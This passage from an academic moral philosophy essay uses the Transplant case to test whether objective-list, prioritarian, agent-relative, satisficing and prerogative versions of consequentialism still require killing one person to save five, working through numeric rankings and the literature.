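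Incomparability would make a difference where goods conflict. The clinic for 1,000 labourers produced far more pleasure than the academy for 20 students, but the academy produced far more knowledge and achievement. If these gains are incomparable, the government no longer has to fund the academy, though it may still do so, even if that means closing an existing clinic.

In Transplant the goods do not conflict. On the doctor's longer list, the totals are as follows.

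| Outcome | Pleasure | Knowledge | Friendship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill | 125 | 50 | 75 |
| Refrain | 25 | 10 | 15 |

In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend Strong Pareto, the principle that if one thing is better than another along some dimension and at least as good along all the others, it is better overall. They define a dimension of value as a genuine and distinct respect in which things can be good or bad, to which overall value is responsive. In this table, Kill is better along all three dimensions. A theorist who thinks that nobody can weigh knowledge against friendship still has to rank Kill first, because that ranking doesn't require weighing them.

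She could resist by treating people, rather than goods, as the dimensions. As Hedden and Muñoz note, economists and philosophers who study social choice usually state Pareto principles in terms of what is better for each individual. Kill is worse for Chuck and better for the five patients, so Strong Pareto no longer ranks it first. She could then call the outcomes incomparable, but she would be refusing to compare Chuck's life with other people's, and a hedonist could refuse just as easily.

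Or she could look for incomparability within a single good. Perhaps each friendship is so particular that the patients' friendships, taken together, cannot be compared with Chuck's. Kill is then better on pleasure and not worse on friendship. Hedden and Muñoz reject Super-Strong Pareto, their name for the principle that one thing is better than another if it is better along some dimension and not worse along any. This principle would imply that Kill is better overall, so their reason for rejecting it helps the theorist. Suppose that three people could have the following lives, where "professor+" is a slightly better life as a professor and neither professor's life is comparable with the journalist's.

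| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | journalist | professor+ | professor |
| Second person | professor | journalist | professor+ |
| Third person | professor+ | professor | journalist |

A is better than B for the third person and incomparable with it for the other two, so Super-Strong Pareto ranks A above B. It also ranks B above C because of the first person, and C above A because of the second. The three rankings would form a cycle. Hedden and Muñoz conclude that incomparability along one dimension can count in favour of incomparability overall.

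So a theorist who believes that friendships are incomparable can consistently deny that Kill is better, though it is strange to believe that one person's friendships can't be compared with five people's. Even then, it follows only that the doctor may do either.

### Wholes that are worth less than their parts

A consequentialist can also deny that Kill is better by appealing to Moore's principle of organic unity. If the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, an outcome might contain more of every good and still be worse as a whole. Some consequentialists compare whole worlds directly, without adding up the values of their parts.

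Suppose that Chuck dies of a brain haemorrhage during his check-up and surgeons use his organs to save the five patients. This outcome contains Chuck's death and the same five futures as Kill. Yet hardly anyone would think that these combine badly here, or that it would have been better for Chuck to live and all five patients to die. If Kill is a worse whole than this one, the reason must be that someone killed Chuck. The theorist is then subtracting *v* from the whole instead of from Chuck's life, and 250 − *v* still falls below 50 only when *v* exceeds 200.

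She might answer that the whole is spoiled by people living on a murdered man's organs. Suppose she subtracts 201 units for that, just enough to rule out killing Chuck to save five patients. Now imagine that a stranger has already murdered him, and that a surgeon could use his organs to save four people. Using them gives 200 − 201, or −1, and discarding them gives 0, so the surgeon would have to throw the organs away and let four people die. Subtracting 41 units from each survivor's life avoids this result, but each such life then adds only 9 units to the outcome. A surgeon who could save either one patient with ordinary medicine or four with the murdered man's organs would have to save the one, because 50 is more than 36.

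Chang argued that extra pleasure can make a life worse overall by unbalancing it, even if the life is no worse in any respect. Hedden and Muñoz reply, as part of a general point about organic unities, that if lopsidedness makes a life worse, then balance is a dimension of value too. They compare a life with 50 units of pleasure and 50 of meaning to one with 100 of pleasure and 50 of meaning. If balance is scored as minus twice the gap between pleasure and meaning, the first life scores 0 for balance and the second scores −100. The second life is then worse in one respect, so Strong Pareto doesn't rank it above the first.

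Similarly, anyone who thinks Kill is better on every listed good but worse as a whole should be able to name a further respect in which it is worse. The killing is the obvious candidate. A holist who ranks Refrain first without naming one is consistent, but she has no explanation of why Refrain is better, and she can hardly use the ranking as her reason for thinking the doctor should refrain.

### Averages, priority and the worst off

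Other proposals change how different people's well-being is combined. From now on, the well-being of Chuck, Ann, Ben, Cass, Dan and Eve, in that order, is (0, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50) under Kill and (50, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) under Refrain. All six are assumed to have had equally good lives so far.

Average utilitarians rank outcomes by well-being per person. As Roberts (2002) observes in *A New Way of Doing the Best That We Can*, averaging still means adding up well-being before dividing it. The same six people appear in both lists, so dividing by six cannot change which total is higher. Averaging only over the survivors would give 50 for both outcomes, but then killing anyone whose prospects were below average would count as an improvement.

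Prioritarians give more weight to a benefit the worse off its recipient is. A simple way to do this is to add up the square roots of people's levels of well-being instead of the levels themselves, so that going from 0 to 10 counts for more than going from 40 to 50. Leximin, the absolute form of priority, compares the worst off first and then the next worst off.

| Method | Kill | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
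| Total | 250 | 50 |
| Average | 41.7 | 8.3 |
| Priority (sum of square roots) | 35.4 | 7.1 |
| Leximin | 0, then 50 | 0, then 0 |

All four methods favour killing. Changing the weights would not change this, because on any version of priority the difference between the outcomes is four times the weighted value of going from 0 to 50. A concern for equality doesn't protect Chuck either. In both outcomes one person's level differs by 50 from that of the five others, and Kill has the greater total. If the levels in each outcome are arranged from lowest to highest, those in Kill equal or exceed those in Refrain at every position, so Kill comes first in any ranking that treats people anonymously and counts benefits as improvements.

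Priority can change the verdict if people's lives so far have not been equally good. Suppose Chuck has had 20 units of well-being so far and each patient has had 60. If the doctor kills Chuck, his lifetime total is 20 and each patient's is 110. If she refrains, his is 70 and each patient's is 60. Leximin now ranks Refrain first, because the worst-off people have 60 units in Refrain and the worst-off person has 20 in Kill. The square-root version still favours killing him, by 56.9 to 47.1.

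Leximin protects Chuck here because his life has been hard, not because the doctor would have to kill him. In Foot's example of the scarce drug, it would give the whole dose to one badly-off patient and let five others die. It can also require a killing that utilitarianism merely permits. Suppose instead that Chuck has had 60 units so far and Ann, the only patient, has had 20. If the doctor kills Chuck, his life comes to 60 and Ann's to 70. If the doctor refrains, his comes to 110 and Ann's to 20. The total is 130 either way, so utilitarianism permits both. Leximin requires the doctor to kill Chuck for his organs, because the worse-off life then comes to 60 rather than 20. The square-root version also requires the killing, by 16.1 to 15.0.

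### Taurek and the numbers

All these methods give some weight to the number of people who benefit. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, argued that we should not. In his central case he faces the same choice as Foot's doctors, between one patient who needs all of a scarce drug and five who need a fifth each. Taurek thought that he would have no duty to save the five, and that he might toss a coin to give each of the six an equal chance.

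Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, summarised one of Taurek's arguments, using a choice between saving one stranger's life and another stranger's arm.

1. If the choice belonged to the man whose arm was at risk, he would be morally permitted to save his arm.
2. What we ought to do must be the same as what he ought to do.
3. So it cannot be true that we ought to save the life.

Parfit asked whether some difference between us and the person whose arm is at stake could give us a duty that he does not have. A natural answer is that he would be giving up his own arm and we would not. If people may give their own interests extra weight, the second premise is false and the argument fails. But someone who accepts both premises can extend the argument to cases involving different numbers of people. They can argue that because Chuck may keep his organs even though five people need them, the doctor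 cannot have a duty to take them.

That conclusion removes the duty to kill Chuck, but it doesn't forbid the doctor to kill him. The course notes *Do Numbers Count?* (2021) likewise stress that, in the drug case, Taurek thinks you may give the drug to the five but don't have to. A doctor who considered only what each person would gain or lose, and who followed Taurek about numbers, could toss a coin and operate if it came up tails. She would be treating Transplant as a choice between Chuck's life and one other person's, where even an ordinary maximiser may kill if nothing else is at stake.

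A prohibition would follow from a different first premise. Most people think that Ann may not kill Chuck to save herself. If what the doctor ought to do must be the same as what Ann ought to do, the doctor may not kill him either. But the premise that Ann may not kill Chuck is itself a claim about which acts are permissible, and it doesn't come from any view about how to combine lives.

Taurek was writing about rescue, and his view does not commit him to letting the doctor operate. *Taurek's Three Arguments* says that he was interested in what philosophers usually call requirements of benevolence, as opposed to justice. He could consistently hold that benevolence leaves the doctor free to favour either side but that justice forbids her to cut Chuck up. That prohibition would belong to a theory of right action that he had not derived from his scepticism about numbers.

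### The separateness of persons

Taurek's reluctance to add up different people's losses resembles Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". That complaint can be read in several ways, with different consequences for Chuck.

Nozick's version is about compensation. Someone who endures a dentist visit is better off later, but a person who suffers for others "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice". This is true of Chuck, but Gustafsson's reply applies here too, since the patients also die without compensation if the doctor refrains. Compensation also cannot be necessary for every justified loss. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer point out that anyone who supports taxing the rich to help people in need accepts imposing a cost on one person to benefit another. Temkin (2009) suggests that attention to the separateness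 of individuals may have led some philosophers to confuse compensation with moral balancing. Five people's survival could morally outweigh Chuck's death even though it doesn't compensate him.

Another reading is that utilitarians treat people as replaceable. Chappell and Meissner imagine Connie, who has enough antidote for only one of two poisoned people and feels as indifferent between them as between a $20 bill and two tens, which seems a deep moral mistake. They reply that a utilitarian can value each person's happiness separately. Connie should then feel torn, and should regret the loss for the sake of the person she doesn't save. Something similar can happen within one life. In an example that Heathwood takes from Michael Stocker, someone rightly chooses a day on the beach over a philosophical discussion, yet it seems reasonable for her to regret the understanding she missed. Nobody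 has a comparable reason to regret missing a medium milkshake after choosing a large one. A doctor who valued Chuck's happiness separately would grieve for him in particular, but the maximising rule would still require her to operate.

On the remaining reading, the separateness of persons rules out adding up their gains and losses, and requires an outcome that is acceptable to each individual. Brink (1993) disagrees, and argues in *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory* that a utilitarianism which aggregates but gives priority to the worse off is compatible with the separateness of persons. Hirose (2013) examines several interpretations of that idea and concludes that none justifies rejecting aggregation.

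If Brink is right, respecting the separateness of persons does not rule out killing Chuck, because priority to the worse off also favours killing him when all six have had equally good lives. If Brink is wrong and no aggregation is allowed, the doctor must look for the outcome that is most acceptable to each person. Thomas Nagel proposed choosing the result that is least unacceptable to the person to whom it is most unacceptable. Killing is most unacceptable to Chuck, who would lose 50 units, and refraining is just as unacceptable to Ann. The two outcomes tie, so Nagel's test, like Taurek's view, permits either act. Giving everyone a veto would not decide between them, since Chuck would veto killing and Ann would veto refraining.

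Fischer (2024), in *Consequentialism and the separateness of persons*, complains that existing interpretations are often unclear or too lenient on consequentialism, because they attack parts of it that its defenders can amend. The various amendments to aggregation suggest that it is one of those parts. But Nozick also objected that sacrificing someone for others uses him. Chuck, unlike Ann, can make that complaint, because the doctor would not be using Ann by failing to save her. The complaint applies even if the doctor has compared the six lives correctly, since it is about what she would be doing to Chuck.

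## Ranking outcomes differently for each agent

Chuck's complaint about being used seems to concern what the doctor does to him, not how things turn out. But if an outcome includes everything that would be the case if she acted, it includes the fact that she killed him. She could then rank that outcome below one in which she kills nobody and more people die, so choosing the highest-ranked outcome would mean sparing him. Philosophers call this kind of rewriting "consequentialising". It seriously challenges any clean split between what a theory counts and its rule for how to act, because a prohibition can apparently be moved from the choice rule into the ranking without changing any verdict.

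### Writing the prohibition into the ranking

Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, explains how to construct a consequentialist counterpart to a moral theory. The counterpart ranks outcomes by whatever considerations the original theory uses to decide which acts are right. If the original theory forbids breaking promises, its counterpart treats a broken promise as a bad consequence.

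Adding *v* to every killing was an attempt of this kind, but it failed in the hostage case, where a gang will murder five people unless the doctor kills Chuck. Treating this particular doctor's killings as worse than other people's would not help. Schroeder (2007) points out in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’* that if one person's murders were worse on everybody's ranking, other people would have to commit murders themselves to stop that person from committing one. The prohibition applies to everyone, so each person needs a ranking on which the killings they commit are especially bad.

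For the hostage case, the method works as follows.

1. Describe each outcome fully enough to show who kills whom.
2. Find out what the prohibition requires. Here, the doctor may not kill Chuck even to stop the gang from killing five people.
3. On the doctor's ranking, subtract enough for her own killings to put that outcome last.
4. Give everyone else a ranking of the same form, with the large penalty attached to that person's own killings.
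5. Keep the maximising rule, but have each agent apply it to his or her own ranking.

Suppose, as before, that each remaining life is worth 50 units. In each person's ranking, a killing by that person subtracts 300 units and a killing by someone else subtracts 10.

| Outcome | Doctor's ranking | Bystander's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor kills Chuck and the five live | 250 − 300 = −50 | 250 − 10 = 240 |
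| The doctor refuses and the gang kills the five | 50 − 50 = 0 | 50 − 50 = 0 |

The doctor must refuse to kill Chuck. The bystander ranks her killing him above her refusing, although he too would have to refuse if the gang asked him to do it. In the original Transplant, refusing scores 50 on both rankings because nobody kills the patients, so the doctor must still refuse and the bystander still prefers that she kill Chuck.

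These rankings also avoid the problem that *v* created for the paramedic, who had to let five people die of disease to stop one murder. Because someone else would commit the murder, stopping it is now worth only 60 units to her ranking, so she delivers the medicine, which is worth 250. The theorist can increase the penalty for a person's own killings without affecting this result. With a penalty of 300, the doctor would have to kill Chuck if there were six hostages, but with a penalty of 6,000 she would spare him even if there were a hundred. James Dreier's *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993) suggests making a prohibition absolute by giving the forbidden act a lexically prior negative weight.

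It may seem strange that a decent bystander should hope the doctor kills Chuck. Amartya Sen introduced rankings of this kind in *Rights and Agency* (1982) and defended the underlying idea a year later with the example of Othello. He asked why Desdemona's death must have the same moral value from the position of Othello, her husband and killer, as from that of someone uninvolved.

### Killing now to avoid killing later

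A ranking that differs only from person to person still requires the doctor to minimise her own killings over her lifetime. Suppose the gang offers her a large fee to kill Chuck today or, failing that, to kill the five hostages tomorrow. The gang will kill nobody. She knows she will kill the hostages tomorrow if she turns down the money today, although she will be free to refuse. If she kills Chuck today, she will never kill again.

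Killing Chuck scores −50 on her ranking, as before. If she refuses, she will kill five people tomorrow, and the outcome scores 50 − 1,500, or −1,450, so the maximising rule requires her to kill him. The rule evaluates today's refusal by what would actually follow it, including tomorrow's killings, so it gives this result even if one objects that she ought to refuse on both days.

Most people who accept the prohibition would say that she still may not kill Chuck. To get this result, the theorist can make the ranking relative to times as well as agents, an idea that Schroeder attributes to Jennie Louise and Michael Smith. The doctor's killings then subtract 300 units at the time she commits them and 10 at all other times, the same as anyone else's killings.

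| Ranking | Kill Chuck today | Refuse today and kill the five tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Relative to the doctor only | 250 − 300 = −50 | 50 − 1,500 = −1,450 |
| Relative to the doctor today | 250 − 300 = −50 | 50 − 50 = 0 |
| Relative to the doctor tomorrow | 250 − 10 = 240 | 50 − 1,500 = −1,450 |

She now has to refuse today. She has to refuse again tomorrow, since sparing all six people would score 300, although she knows she won't.

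Her rankings for today and tomorrow put the same two outcomes in opposite orders, even though she learns nothing overnight. This reversal is harder to justify than the difference between the doctor's ranking and the bystander's. People plausibly have a special responsibility for what they themselves do, but she will be just as responsible for tomorrow's killings as for today's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* leaves open whether consequentialisers can plausibly explain why someone may not break a prohibition once to avoid breaking it more often.

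### Does every moral theory have a consequentialist equivalent?

Once rankings can vary with agents and times, they may seem able to represent any moral theory. Dreier suggested as much in 1993. He wanted to spare defenders of common-sense morality the embarrassment of seeming to say that people must sometimes do less good than they could. He answered that these defenders maximise the good like everyone else, but understand it in an agent-centred way. Louise argued for a similarly broad "consequentialist umbrella" in 2004. In *In Defense of Consequentializing* (2011), Dreier states the Extensional Equivalence Thesis: for each plausible moral view there is a consequentialist view that agrees with it about the status of every act. Portmore defended the project in a 2009 survey article and in the book *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011).

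Ranking the outcome of every act the original theory permits above the outcome of every alternative it forbids seems to guarantee the equivalence, since maximising then reproduces the theory's verdicts. But this ranking gives the doctor no guidance, because nobody can construct it without already knowing whether she may kill Chuck.

Dreier and Louise conclude from the equivalence that a prohibition and a ranking that always agree about what to do are two notations for one theory, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. On this view, it doesn't matter whether we say that the doctor may not kill Chuck or that the outcome in which she kills him is worse relative to her.

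But agreement about verdicts seems too weak to show that two theories are the same. The encyclopedia describes how to "Kantianise" utilitarianism by adding to Kant's ethics the assumption that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure. A theologian could reach the same verdicts by holding that God wills people to maximise pleasure. These theories agree on every case but give different reasons. If the theologian came to believe that God willed cruelty, he would have to change his verdicts, but the utilitarian would not. So the fact that a prohibition can be rewritten as a ranking is no more evidence for consequentialism than the fact that utilitarianism can be rewritten in Kantian terms is evidence for Kant's ethics.

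### Brown's three conditions

*Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) argues that the equivalence fails even if the theories only have to agree about verdicts. Brown seems to have changed his mind, since Schroeder lists an unpublished 2004 draft with the same title among the defences of the equivalence. In the 2011 paper, Brown defines consequentialism as the claim that there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds such that an act is right if and only if its outcome is at least as good as that of every available alternative. He proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions.

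| Condition | What it requires | Theories that fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent neutrality | If two agents face the same set of possible outcomes, the same choices are right for both. | Theories with constraints or special duties to family and friends |
| No moral dilemmas | In every situation at least one choice is right. | Theories with absolute prohibitions that can conflict |
| Dominance | If *x* is right and *y* wrong when both are available, *y* is never right when *x* is available. | Satisficing, and some theories that permit self-sacrifice |

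The prohibition on killing Chuck fails the condition of agent neutrality. In one possible world, the doctor commits a murder and a stranger commits none, and in another, the stranger commits one and the doctor none. If each of them could choose between these worlds, the prohibition would require each to choose the one in which the other is the murderer. A single ranking can't support both choices, because it would have to place each world above the other.

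Dominance is less intuitive. One of Brown's examples of a theory that violates it is Theodore Sider's self-other utilitarianism, which permits an act if it is best for everyone in total or best for everyone except the agent. Suppose an agent can produce (1, 1), (0, 1) or (1, 0), where the first number is her own well-being and the second is another person's. She may choose (1, 1), which has the highest total, or (0, 1), which is as good as possible for the other person, but not (1, 0). If (1, 1) becomes unavailable, she may choose either remaining option, so (1, 0) changes from wrong to right even though (0, 1) is still available. A separate ranking for each agent can't reproduce this change, because only one agent is choosing. The theorist would also need a separate ranking for each set of options.

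Brown considers allowing agent-relative value by ranking pairs of a world and a person. The table for the hostage case does this implicitly, since it has one score for the doctor and one for the bystander for the same outcome. He objects that many rankings of pairs would do equally well, so there is no unique ranking that everyone maximises. The doctor never has to choose between an outcome as scored for her and an outcome as scored for the bystander, so we could add 1,000 to all the bystander's scores without changing what anyone must do.

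This point has limited force against Sen and Portmore, because they don't need to compare one person's scores with another's and can accept that each agent has a different thing to maximise. Brown himself says that such views are coherent and objects only to describing them as maximising a single good. His other conditions threaten the equivalence thesis more, though its defenders have replies. Dreier regards theories that allow moral dilemmas as implausible, and Martin Peterson represents dilemmas with a cyclic ranking, so that whichever outcome the agent chooses, another available outcome ranks higher.

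*The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* goes further than Brown and argues that even Aristotelian virtue ethics and Kantian ethics cannot be successfully rewritten as forms of consequentialism. The rewriting either leaves out something that affects their verdicts or includes so much that no substantive form of consequentialism remains.

### What "better relative to the doctor" means

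Schroeder accepts that agent-relative rankings have the right structure to reproduce constraints, but he objects that nobody has said what they rank. Consequentialists use the ordinary word "better", and most people can judge whether pain or pleasure makes things better, but "better relative to the doctor" is a technical phrase. To show how little we learn from this phrase, he imagines a theory on which everyone must produce the most of what is "orange relative to" that person. If "good relative to" has no meaning beyond its role in the theory, the agent-relative theory and the orange theory differ only in name, and neither seems attractive.

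"Better relative to the doctor" cannot mean "better for the doctor". People sometimes have to make real sacrifices to keep promises or care for their families, and what they ought to do is then best relative to them but worse for them. The phrase also cannot mean that the outcome is better from her point of view, if having a point of view is having an opinion about what is better. The theory would then explain the prohibition by supposing that she wrongly believes her one murder to be worse than the gang's five.

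Portmore replies that one outcome is better relative to the doctor than another if she ought to prefer it. People have judgements about what someone ought to prefer before they accept any theory. In the encyclopedia's example, a rescuer named Sergio can save only one of two groups of drowning people. A parent whose child is in the smaller group ought to prefer that Sergio save that group, even if Sergio ought to save the larger one. Here the judgement about what the parent ought to prefer doesn't simply repeat a judgement about what Sergio ought to do.

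Schroeder counters by supposing that an outcome is neutrally better, or better without relativity to anyone, when *everyone* ought to prefer it. If it is neutrally better that the doctor kill Chuck than that the gang kill five people, then everyone, including the doctor, ought to prefer that she kill him. Killing him is then also better relative to her, but the theory needs it to be worse. A natural response is to define the neutral sense by what people ought to prefer from an impartial standpoint, such as that of a bystander with no connection to anyone involved. The parent and the doctor don't occupy that standpoint, so their preferences may differ from the bystander's, which seems enough to block the contradiction.

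This reply, however, weakens Dreier and Portmore's claim that agent-relative theories keep what is most appealing about consequentialism, the idea that it can never be wrong to bring about the best outcome. In the hostage case, the doctor would do wrong by bringing about the outcome that is best from an impartial standpoint. Agent-relative theories keep only the idea that it can't be wrong to bring about the outcome one ought to prefer. Benjamin Sachs points out that a non-consequentialist can accept this too, by adopting the same preferences and denying only that they explain why acts are right or wrong.

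### Why the doctor should prefer not to kill

Portmore thinks that killing Chuck is wrong because the doctor ought to prefer the outcome in which she refrains. Critics reverse this explanation. They think that she ought to prefer that outcome because killing him is wrong, much as W. D. Ross thought that broken promises are bad only because it is wrong to break them.

Portmore needs a reason for the doctor to prefer not killing Chuck that doesn't already assume the killing is wrong. If the reason is her special responsibility for her own acts, she seems to care more about her own moral purity than about Chuck. Christopher Howard calls such a preference self-indulgent. The encyclopedia offers a better reason: Chuck is owed respect as an end in himself, so the doctor ought to prefer that she not use him as a mere means. This answers Howard's complaint, but it also makes ranking the outcomes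 seem unnecessary, because anyone who accepts that she must respect Chuck in this way already has a reason for her not to kill him.

Emet, in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, argues that constraints do not fit any theory that grounds all reasons in value, and that the agent-relative approach gives up the impartiality that attracts many people to consequentialism. Others have tried to keep constraints without making value relative. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, argues that there are agent-neutral versions of deontology. A simple attempt would have everyone subtract 300 units for any killing committed to prevent other killings. The doctor and the bystander would then agree that she should spare Chuck. But if five colleagues were each about to kill a patient to save hostages, and she could stop them only by killing Chuck, the same ranking would require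 her to kill him. Nathan Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, instead keeps value neutral but has agents assess outcomes in first-personal terms, as "I kill him" rather than "the doctor kills him".

Michael Smith is one of the defenders of agent-relative value whom Schroeder criticises. More recently, in *The Ethics of Agency* (Smith 2025), he argues that agents have to balance two principles, of which the first resembles deontology and the second consequentialism.

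### Why the list cannot supply the difference

The doctor and the bystander can agree completely about well-being. On both rankings, Chuck loses 50 units by dying and each hostage who lives gains 50. If being killed is a further misfortune for Chuck, it is equally bad for him whether the doctor or the gang kills him, and no matter who ranks the outcomes. A theory of well-being therefore can't explain why the same killing subtracts 300 units on one ranking and 10 on the other.

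As with *v*, a hedonist can adopt the same penalties, and she then spares Chuck in the hostage case without adding anything to her list of goods. A list theorist who subtracts only 10 units for every killing, including any she commits herself, has to kill him.

The best way to get the difference from an objective list is probably to count virtue as part of well-being and have each agent give extra weight to her own well-being. Suppose the doctor has 50 units of well-being ahead of her, would lose 30 units of virtue by killing Chuck, and gives her own well-being ten times the weight of anyone else's. Leaving aside the separate penalties for killing, she spares him because her loss of virtue counts for 300 units, more than the net 200 units that killing him would gain for the others. But suppose instead that she will die unless she takes Chuck's heart for herself. Killing him leaves her with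 20 units, which count for 200, while refusing leaves only Chuck's 50, so she has to kill him. To protect him in both cases, her ranking must give special weight to what she does rather than to what is good for her.

### Maximising as such, or maximising neutral well-being?

The agent-relative doctor follows the rule of choosing the highest-ranked outcome and still spares Chuck. So the rule requires her to sacrifice one person for several only when it is combined with certain rankings, such as one that depends on well-being alone and is the same for every agent.

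The three-outcome argument shows how her ranking departs from well-being. Suppose the gang will kill Chuck, Ben, Cass, Dan and Eve unless the doctor kills Chuck, and Ann is safe either way. Killing Chuck is better for four people and worse for nobody, since he is about to die anyway, so the Pareto principle ranks it first. On the doctor's ranking, killing him scores 250 − 300, or −50, and refusing scores 50 − 50, or 0, so she has to let all five die. Many people would think that she may kill Chuck. She could reduce the penalty to 100 when the victim would be killed anyway, but she would then be revising her view about when people may kill, since Chuck's well-being is the same under either penalty.

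Philosophers disagree about whether a theory with such a ranking is consequentialist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some, including Philip Pettit, reserve the name for agent-neutral theories, while others, including John Broome, use it more broadly. On the narrow usage, we can say that changing the list does not remove the requirement to sacrifice Chuck from maximising consequentialism. The broad usage requires restricting that claim to theories that maximise an agent-neutral ranking of well-being.

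The qualified claim is still substantive because it applies to the theory objective-list utilitarians usually present, an improvement on hedonism that keeps the impartial concern for everyone's good. Consequentialising does show that the division between ranking and choice rule is less fixed than the four-step account suggested. A theorist can write "do not kill Chuck" as a limit on what the doctor may choose or as a penalty in her ranking of outcomes. But the theorist can't write it as a fact about how well Chuck's life goes, because his life goes equally badly when someone else kills him.

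## Keeping the list but not the direct maximising rule: satisficing, prerogatives and rule consequentialism

A doctor who must always bring about the best outcome may have to give up her own life as well as Chuck's. Suppose Chuck has gone home and the only compatible organs in the hospital are the doctor's. If she lets a colleague remove them, the five patients live and she dies, for a total of 250. If she refuses, the total is 50. These are the same totals as in Transplant, so a maximiser who must kill Chuck there must sacrifice herself here.

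Many consequentialists think at least one of these demands is excessive. Some keep the agent-neutral ranking of outcomes but change the rule for choosing among them. The doctor below still counts pleasure, knowledge and friendship, and *L* is still 50, so any new verdict must come from the new rule.

### Good enough outcomes

Michael Slote proposed satisficing consequentialism in 1984. On this view an act is right if its outcome is good enough, even if the agent could have produced a better one. Hurka (2014), in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, distinguishes two versions. Absolute-level satisficing requires an outcome to reach a fixed threshold of goodness, while comparative satisficing requires it to be reasonably close to the best available.

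If the threshold is 50, the doctor may either kill Chuck or spare him. If it is 200, only killing him is good enough. If it is 300, neither act is good enough, and satisficers can tell her to do the best she can, which again means killing him. No threshold makes killing wrong and refraining right, because the better outcome meets any threshold that the worse one meets. The comparative version gives similar results. Refraining produces a fifth of what killing produces, so she may refrain only if 20% of the best is close enough. The same figures apply to her own organs, so she may keep them if the threshold is 50 but not if it is 200.

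Ben Bradley objected in 2006 that satisficing can permit people to prevent good outcomes for no reason. Suppose the five patients are recovering without any help, and the doctor could poison some of them. Poisoning one reduces the total from 250 to 200, which is good enough even on the higher threshold. The threshold of 50, which is low enough to let her spare Chuck, also lets her murder four patients for nothing. So does the comparative version if 20% of the best is enough. A longer list of goods doesn't help, because the surviving patient's life still meets the threshold.

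Satisficing also gives odd results when nobody does any harm. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Hooker adapts an example from Tim Mulgan in which one button would save fifty people from terrible pain and another would save forty-nine. Pressing either requires no sacrifice. A satisficer presumably has to say that saving forty-nine is permissible, but most people think it would be wrong to leave the fiftieth person in pain for no reason.

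One way to rule out the poisoning is to require people to improve on what would happen if they did nothing, without requiring them to bring about the best outcome they can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this progressive consequentialism. But in Transplant the only way to improve on doing nothing is to kill Chuck, so the doctor would have to kill him.

### Limits on what morality can ask

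Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing*, offers a better repair. He thinks the point of allowing less than the best is to avoid asking too much of people, so the limit should apply to the burden on the agent, not the goodness of the outcome. On his rule, an act is permissible if and only if it produces at least as much good as every alternative that is either acceptably burdensome or no more burdensome than the act itself.

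Under this rule, the doctor may not poison anyone, since leaving the patients alone is better and no harder. It also forbids pressing the button that saves forty-nine. Even someone who volunteers for a greater sacrifice than morality can demand must do as much good as she can at that level of burden.

If a burden is a loss of well-being, the list affects how much a person can be morally required to do. A doctor who would have to move abroad to do more good might lose close friends, and a hedonist would count only the pleasure she lost with them. Chappell instead measures burdens by the willpower an act takes. He compares someone who would have to decide to donate a large part of her savings with someone who set up the same donation while sleepwalking and need only leave it in place. Both would give the same amount, but the first would need more willpower. A lazy person may also find it very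 hard to start exercising, even though exercise would be good for him. On this account, losing her friends limits what the doctor must do only to the extent that it makes it harder for her to bring herself to move.

Giving up her own organs would presumably take more willpower than morality can demand, so the doctor may refuse. She may also spare Chuck if killing him would exceed that limit, but a doctor who could kill him without exceeding it has to operate. Neither doctor would act wrongly by killing him, because no alternative produces more good. Chappell would not regard this as an oversight, since he takes adequate moral concern to be concern for the welfare of sentient beings, without any intrinsic concern for constraints.

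### Scheffler's prerogative

Samuel Scheffler had already proposed a limit on moral demands in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). His "agent-centred prerogative" permits people to give their own interests more weight than other people's. In a simple version, an agent may multiply her own gains and losses by any factor from 1 to *M* and then do whatever comes out best.

If *M* is 10, the doctor may count her own life as worth up to 500 units. The five patients' lives are together worth 250, so she may keep her organs. She may also count her life as worth 50 and give up her organs. With eleven patients the total is 550, so she has to sacrifice herself whichever factor she uses.

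The prerogative helps Chuck much less, because *M* multiplies only the doctor's own gains and losses. If she would lose nothing by killing him, the totals are 250 and 50 whatever the value of *M*, so she has to kill him. If she would lose something, she may refrain only if her loss is at least 20 units, because ten times that loss would match the net 200 units that others would gain.

A longer list can change what the doctor may do. Suppose she would feel no remorse but would lose 30 units of virtue by killing Chuck. If virtue is on her list, she may multiply that loss by ten, to 300, and refuse to operate. A hedonist in her position would lose nothing and have to operate. But virtue still doesn't make the killing wrong. The doctor may instead use a factor of 1, compare 250 − 30 = 220 with 50, and kill him. Her virtue did forbid the killing in the earlier example, where she had to give her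 own well-being ten times the weight of anyone else's. Scheffler makes the extra weight optional, so it can permit her to refrain but can't require her to.

Scheffler intended this result. He thought people's natural concern with their own lives and projects could justify letting them do less than the best. He found no comparable justification for constraints, and it seemed paradoxical to him to forbid someone to kill even when doing so would prevent more killings.

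Shelly Kagan objected in 1984 that the prerogative permits too much. If someone may keep $10,000 that would save a stranger's life, she may also kill her uncle to inherit $10,000, because in both cases she ends up $10,000 better off and someone else dies. Suppose Chuck is the doctor's rival for a research post, and she would gain 6 units of achievement if he died. Multiplied by 10, her gain counts as 60 units, which is more than the 50 he would lose, so the prerogative permits her to murder him for the job.

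In "Prerogatives Without Restrictions" (1992), Scheffler considered limiting the prerogative so that people may allow harm for the sake of their own projects but may not cause it. The doctor may then keep $10,000 that would have saved a stranger, but she may not kill Chuck to get his job. This limit doesn't quite bring constraints back, because she may still cause harm when that produces the best outcome, as when she kills Chuck to give his organs to five patients. But if the difference between causing and allowing harm matters when she wants a job, it is hard to see why it stops mattering when the patients need organs.

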